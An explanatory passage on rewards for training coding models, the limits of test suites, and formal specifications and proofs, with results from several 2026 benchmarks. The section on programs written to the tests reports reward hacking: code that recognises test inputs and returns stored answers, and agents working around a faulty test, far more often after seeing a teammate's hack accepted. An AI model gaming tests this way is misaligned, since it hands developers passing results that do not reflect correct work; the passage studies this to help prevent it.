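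CodeLift also scores the code at earlier points in the agent's work, so useful edits can earn credit even if a later edit spoils the result. The table shows pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified and on the Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro.

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (Python) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0% | 12.2% |
| Binary | 34.6% | 16.5% |
| Harmonic mean of the two pass rates | 34.5% | 16.9% |
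| CodeLift, final patch only | 35.8% | 19.9% |
| CodeLift, with earlier versions | 38.3% | 20.2% |

Balancing the tests for new and existing behaviour with a harmonic mean prevented the collapse but did no better than the binary reward. CodeLift's weights added 1.2 points on Verified and 3.3 on Pro. The rest of its gain came from scoring earlier versions of the code, which a binary reward can rarely do because unfinished code seldom passes every test.

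Developers still use different rewards. *MAS-OPD* (2026), a method for training several cooperating models, uses the plain fraction of tests passed. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (2026) describes a compromise that gives 1 for a full pass and otherwise 0.6 times the fraction passed. A program that fails one of 20 tests earns 0.57 instead of 0.95, which leaves a large reward for fixing the last mistake.

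### Programs written to the tests

Both rewards depend entirely on the tests, so training can favour programs that pass them without solving the task. For example, a program might recognise the test inputs and return stored answers. If it passes every test, it earns the same reward as a correct program, and training makes similar programs more likely. Researchers use the term reward hacking for earning a high reward by exploiting flaws in the grading.

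A wrong program that passes by accident has the same effect, and the model may then repeat the same mistake on other problems. As the model learns the mistake or the trick, more of its programs pass, so the training score rises without the model getting better at the task.

When a wrong program passes the tests, GRPO reinforces it most strongly on the problems that the model finds hardest. With a binary reward and 16 programs per problem, a program that is the only one to pass gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.9. If eight pass, each gets an advantage of 1. On a problem that the model can't solve, the only program to pass may be a wrong one, which then gets the maximum advantage.

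In a 2025 Anthropic study, models that learned to exploit the grading during reinforcement learning on coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. Golechha, Black and Bloom summarise the study in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

Other measurements show how often finished models write code aimed at the tests. In *Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives*, models rebuilt software using the project's own tests as both the specification and the grading standard. Two people read 120 programs from each of two setups and found that 4.2% and 7.5%, respectively, contained special cases for the tests.

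The rate of reward hacking depends strongly on the situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and told them not to work around it. Of agents working alone, 7% broke the rule, but 94% did so after seeing a teammate's rule-breaking program marked as accepted. Telling agents that passing the visible tests meant acceptance also made a difference. Of 68 agents who worked alone and read this statement, 30 broke the rule, compared with 4 of 68 agents who worked in teams and did not read it.

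These figures come mostly from one OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every case. Vaid also tested finished models without further training, so the experiments measure how readily models cheat but can't show how much of that tendency came from training on test results.

Developers can block some shortcuts. Xu and colleagues cut off network access and removed each repository's history so that agents could not look up the original fix. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* sets the reward to −1 if a program makes prohibited edits. Hidden tests and stronger suites also help. But a training run may test hundreds of thousands of sampled programs with the same suite, which gives the model many chances to learn mistakes that the tests still miss.

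## Specifications and proofs in place of examples

A test suite is a finite list of examples, so a program can pass it and still fail on other inputs. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. According to the newsletter article *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, he made an exception for functions with a finite set of inputs, since a programmer could test them all. Testing every input is rarely practical. A function of two 32-bit integers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion of them per second would need almost 600 years.

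Programmers can write a rule that every output must satisfy instead of listing examples. They can then check the program against the rule on many generated inputs, or prove that it satisfies the rule on every valid input.

### What passing a test suite establishes

Passing tests is still evidence of correctness. The blog post *complementary validation* (2008) argues that testing can lower the estimated probability of running into a bug, and under certain conditions a simple formula gives the size of the reduction.

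Suppose a program fails on a share $p$ of the inputs that it will meet in use. If a tester draws $N$ inputs independently from those same conditions of use, the program passes all of them with probability $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

If a program passes all $N$ tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about $3/N$, because a program with a higher failure rate would pass them all less than 5% of the time.

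| Independent tests, all passed | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 8 (about the HumanEval average) | 31% |
| 21 (about the APPS average) | 13% |
| 764 (the HumanEval+ average) | 0.4% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% |

These limits don't apply to benchmark tests, which don't meet the condition. People who write tests by hand often pick edge cases, which may be rare in use. Tools such as EvalPlus make small changes to existing inputs, so hundreds of tests may resemble one another. A program that passes 764 such tests may fail less than 0.4% of the time if the tests were harder than ordinary inputs, or more than that if they all missed the same kind of input.

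The $3/N$ limit also fails when a tester generates many programs and keeps one that passes, because more attempts give wrong programs more chances to pass.

### Property-based testing

Property-based tests check a general rule, such as that a sorting function's output is in order, on many generated inputs. For sorting, the programmer writes the rule and a generator of random lists of numbers, and a tool looks for a list on which the function breaks the rule. Claessen and Hughes published an influential tool of this kind, QuickCheck, in 2000.

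If the generator draws each list independently, the $3/N$ limit applies, but only to that rule and to lists like the generated ones. Suppose the rule also requires the function to keep every item, and a faulty function drops repeated numbers. If each list contains ten random numbers between 1 and a million, only about one list in 22,000 has a repeat. The faulty function would pass 1,000 tests about 96% of the time, although it might often fail on real data such as ages or exam marks.

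### A specification for sorting

A formal specification states the rule precisely enough for a computer to check. It usually has a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs for each of them. For a function that sorts numbers, the precondition might be that the input is a list of integers.

The postcondition is easy to get wrong. If it only requires the output to be in order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Requiring the output to contain the same values as the input rules out the empty list but still allows the function to drop or add repeats. The table shows which outputs each version accepts for the input [3,1,3].

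| Output | In order | In order, with the same distinct values | In order, with each value appearing equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| [] | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [1,3] | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| [1,1,3] | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| [1,3,3] | accepts | accepts | accepts |

Only the last version accepts the correct output and nothing else. It doesn't mention how to sort, so it works for any sorting algorithm.

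A specification can also be too strict, and either of its two parts can have either fault. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, illustrate all four cases with a function that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list, or returns −1 if the number is absent.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | It requires each item to be larger than the one before, which excludes lists with repeats |
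| Precondition too loose | It checks the length of the list but not whether the list is sorted |
| Postcondition too strict | It doesn't allow the answer −1 |
| Postcondition too loose | It accepts any position of the number, not only the first |

A wrong program can satisfy a postcondition that is too loose, and a correct program may fail one that is too strict. These errors correspond to false acceptance and false rejection by a test suite.

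### How a proof covers every input

A proof can cover infinitely many lists, as the example of insertion sort shows. The algorithm takes the items one at a time and moves each left past any larger items. To prove it correct, a programmer states a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the loop starts and after every pass. For insertion sort, the invariant is that the first $i$ items are in order and the whole list still contains every value as often as the input did.

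The invariant holds at the start, when $i$ is 0, because the sorted part of the list is empty. Each pass keeps the sorted part in order because the new item stops beside one that is no larger. Each pass also keeps the same items in the list, because moving items neither adds nor removes any. When $i$ reaches the length of the list, the invariant becomes the postcondition. The programmer must also show that the loop ends.

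A computer can check such an argument. Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, turns the program, its specification and its invariants into logical formulas, and an automatic solver tries to prove them. Dafny is a programming language with a similar verifier. In Lean, a proof assistant, the programmer or an AI model writes a more detailed proof, and a core program called the kernel checks it.

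### VeriContest

*VeriContest*, which first appeared in May 2026, tests whether models can write specifications, programs and proofs for Verus. It now has 1,006 problems from LeetCode and Codeforces. GPT-5.5 scored highest of ten models on each of the four tasks below, with one attempt per problem.

| The model receives | It must write | GPT-5.5's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The problem description | A Rust program | 97.51% |
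| The problem description | A specification | 57.16% |
| A correct specification and program | A proof | 13.82% |
| The problem description | All three | 6.76% |

In the proof task, the model adds invariants, intermediate claims and supporting lemmas to the program. The benchmark rejects any attempt that changes the program or specification, and runs Verus in a mode that forbids commands that accept a claim without proof. The median reference proof has 94 lines, compared with 33 for the program.

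Every program in the proof task is correct, so a grader that accepted only the programs GPT-5.5 could prove in one attempt would have wrongly rejected 86% of them. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 proved 20.5% with ten independent attempts, but 48.5% when it could read Verus's error messages and revise its proof for up to ten rounds.

VeriContest also uses wrong outputs to test its own postconditions, which is mutation testing applied to specifications. In the paper, a postcondition is complete if it rejects every wrong output, a property some other papers call soundness. The wrong outputs came from planting mistakes in the reference programs and keeping the answers that differed from the correct ones, and from altering some correct answers directly. A tool called Post2Exe turned each postcondition into an ordinary program and ran it on about 2,250 wrong outputs per problem.

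Post2Exe converted 854 postconditions and detected 60 that accepted a wrong output. One was for a problem that asks for the first and last positions of a number in a list, with −1 for both if the number is absent. The postcondition accepted the impossible positions −9 and −8, so the team added a requirement that each position be −1 or at least 0. Reviewers found 13 more incomplete postconditions among the 152 that the tool couldn't convert.

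Another error resembles the empty-list fault in sorting. In LeetCode problem 1276, a program must find how many of each of two kinds of burger would use up given numbers of tomato and cheese slices, and return an empty list if no combination works. The original postcondition checked the ingredients only when the result had two entries, so it accepted an empty list even when a solution existed. The two reviewers at first disagreed about whether this was a mistake. In total, the team corrected 132 specifications, or 13.1% of the benchmark.

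### How well models write specifications

*CodeSpecBench*, published in April 2026, has models write preconditions and postconditions as ordinary Python functions, so it tests whether they can state the right behaviour without requiring them to know a formal language. It has 2,347 single-function tasks and the 500 repository tasks of SWE-bench Verified. A specification passes only if it accepts every valid example and rejects every invalid one.

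GPT-5-mini had the highest specification pass rate on function tasks, at 48.6%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest on repository tasks, at 20.2%. Models wrote correct programs much more often than correct specifications. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, solved 91.3% of the function tasks but wrote passing specifications for only 41.8%.

In one task, a program must replace every full stop in an internet address with "[.]". A model wrote a correct program, then a postcondition requiring that the output contain no full stops. That postcondition rejects every correct output, because "[.]" contains a full stop.

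On function tasks, specifications were more often too loose than too strict. Gemini 2.5 Pro's specifications accepted all the valid examples on 88.0% of tasks but rejected all the invalid ones on only 54.6%. Some of these failures are minor, because a specification fails if it accepts even one invalid input. Of the invalid inputs that the researchers analysed, 39.2% had the wrong type or format, such as text in place of a number.

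Scores on repository tasks are low partly because the model also has to write code that attaches its checks to the right function in the project. When the researchers supplied that code for 198 issues, GPT-5-mini's pass rate rose from 24.2% to 59.6%. They could do this only for issues on which some specification had already passed, so the sample was probably easier than average.

### Results from late 2026

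The models in CodeSpecBench date from 2025, and later systems do much better, especially at proofs. *AxDafny* (June 2026) reported that a system using Gemini 3.1 Pro had verified 92.7% of DafnyBench, a set of 782 Dafny programs with missing proof hints.

*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) reported proofs for every VeriContest problem, including 61 that the original evaluation had left out. Translating the programs and specifications into Lean gave 1,325 theorems for 1,007 problems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 each.

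This result is not comparable with GPT-5.5's 13.82%, because GPT-5.5 had one attempt and no tools. Opus could run Lean freely and submit each proof for up to 40 official checks, although it never needed more than seven. The researchers also tested Opus on the benchmark's original Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs and allowing ten rounds of revision. Opus proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 in the end. The published Verus proofs may have been in its training data, but no Lean proofs of these theorems existed for it to copy.

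Some other programs are still difficult to prove correct. *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) gave eight agents 159 existing Rust programs with human-written specifications, and allowed most agents 100 tool calls per program. Claude Opus 5.5 proved 73.0% of the specifications, and the next best agent proved 18.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 89.2% of the smaller programs and 50.0% of the larger ones, which averaged 289 lines. Much of the work in the successful proofs went into a few long theorems, mostly about loops and recursion.

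Specification writing has improved too. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to write specifications in Lean, using test results as part of the reward. On 300 LeetCode problems, it wrote an accepted specification on the first attempt 65.7% of the time, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5, the best model in the comparison that had not been trained for the task. With four attempts, it succeeded at least once on 84.3% of the problems. Acceptance depended on tests and AI judges. Two of the researchers checked 100 accepted specifications and found errors in ten.

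Success rates for the whole task remain low, but they come from older models. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) built a system around Claude Opus 4.7 that produced a correct specification, program and proof in 7.79% of attempts on VeriContest's LeetCode problems. A newer model can prove every theorem in the benchmark when given the specification and program, so writing the specification is likely to be the harder part of the task.

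### When a proof establishes too little

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, so it is weak evidence of correctness if the specification requires little. Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt an earlier system that writes Dafny programs and ran it on HumanEval. Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. For these programs, the verifier had checked properties such as whether loops end, but not whether the output was right. The published counts imply that at least 355 of the 1,625 accepted programs (22%) failed the HumanEval+ tests.

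The researchers' own system requires every postcondition to refer to a separately written specification. Even so, 11.5% of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one Rust benchmark, and 14.8% failed on another. Some of these failures may be due to translation into Rust or faulty tests, but a proof can't prevent failures caused by a loose specification.

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a specification that accepts wrong answers. A function should return the shortest list in a collection, but the postcondition requires only that the result have the right length. If the collection contains [1,2] and [3], the answer [9] satisfies it. The study had models write specifications and proofs for 762 tasks, then checked the ones Verus accepted for trivial conditions, wrong behaviour on examples and differences from a reference specification. Only 42.3%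 passed all three checks without a warning.

A warning may be caused by an error in the reference rather than in the generated specification. The researchers reviewed 61 suspicious references and found probable defects in 36. After they repaired one of these references, 10 of the 11 generated specifications that had failed the comparison matched it.

A proof is also uninformative if the specification's precondition excludes every input. Any program satisfies such a specification because there is no valid input on which it could fail. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) shows that a specification can get perfect scores on its postcondition while its precondition excludes every required input.

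### Checking the specification

People have to check that a specification matches what they want, which they may have described only vaguely. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) notes that having a model write the specification only moves the question of trust from the program to the specification. Reading the specification may not be much less work than reading the code, since the median specification in VeriContest has 26 lines and the median program 33.

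The most common automatic check is to run the specification on examples. Agarwal and colleagues used official Codeforces tests and "hacks", inputs that contestants wrote to break one another's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed on 77.8% of 581 problems. Adding more tests steadily lowered the measured success rates, so a small suite can make a specification look better than it is, as it can with a program. An AI judge missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught, so it was not an adequate substitute for them.

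Other methods look for disagreement between two versions of the same requirement. In *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026), one model translates the specification back into English without seeing the original request, and another model compares the translation with the request. The Contrapuntal Languages method has a model write the specification separately in two specially designed languages, and accepts it only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent.

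Each AuXSpec problem has two postconditions, one for proofs and one for running tests, with a proof that they agree. This agreement makes an accidental slip less likely, but both postconditions can still contain the same misunderstanding. An expert found this in 9 of the 300 test problems.

### What remains outside the proof

A proof also depends on how it represents the computer. Li and Wang's translation treats decimal numbers as exact, but a real computer rounds them, so a program with a valid proof can still give a wrong answer. Programmers therefore still have reason to run programs they have proved correct. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned readers about bugs in a piece of code because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it".

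A proof covers speed and readability only if the specification does. Insertion sort satisfies the same postcondition as sorting algorithms that are much faster on long lists. AuXSpec used a separate AI judge to look for programs that were too slow or might never finish, and the judge rejected 19.6% of the programs that had passed every test. A specification can limit the number of steps, but someone then has to prove that the program stays within the limit. Readability is harder to specify because it has no agreed formal definition.
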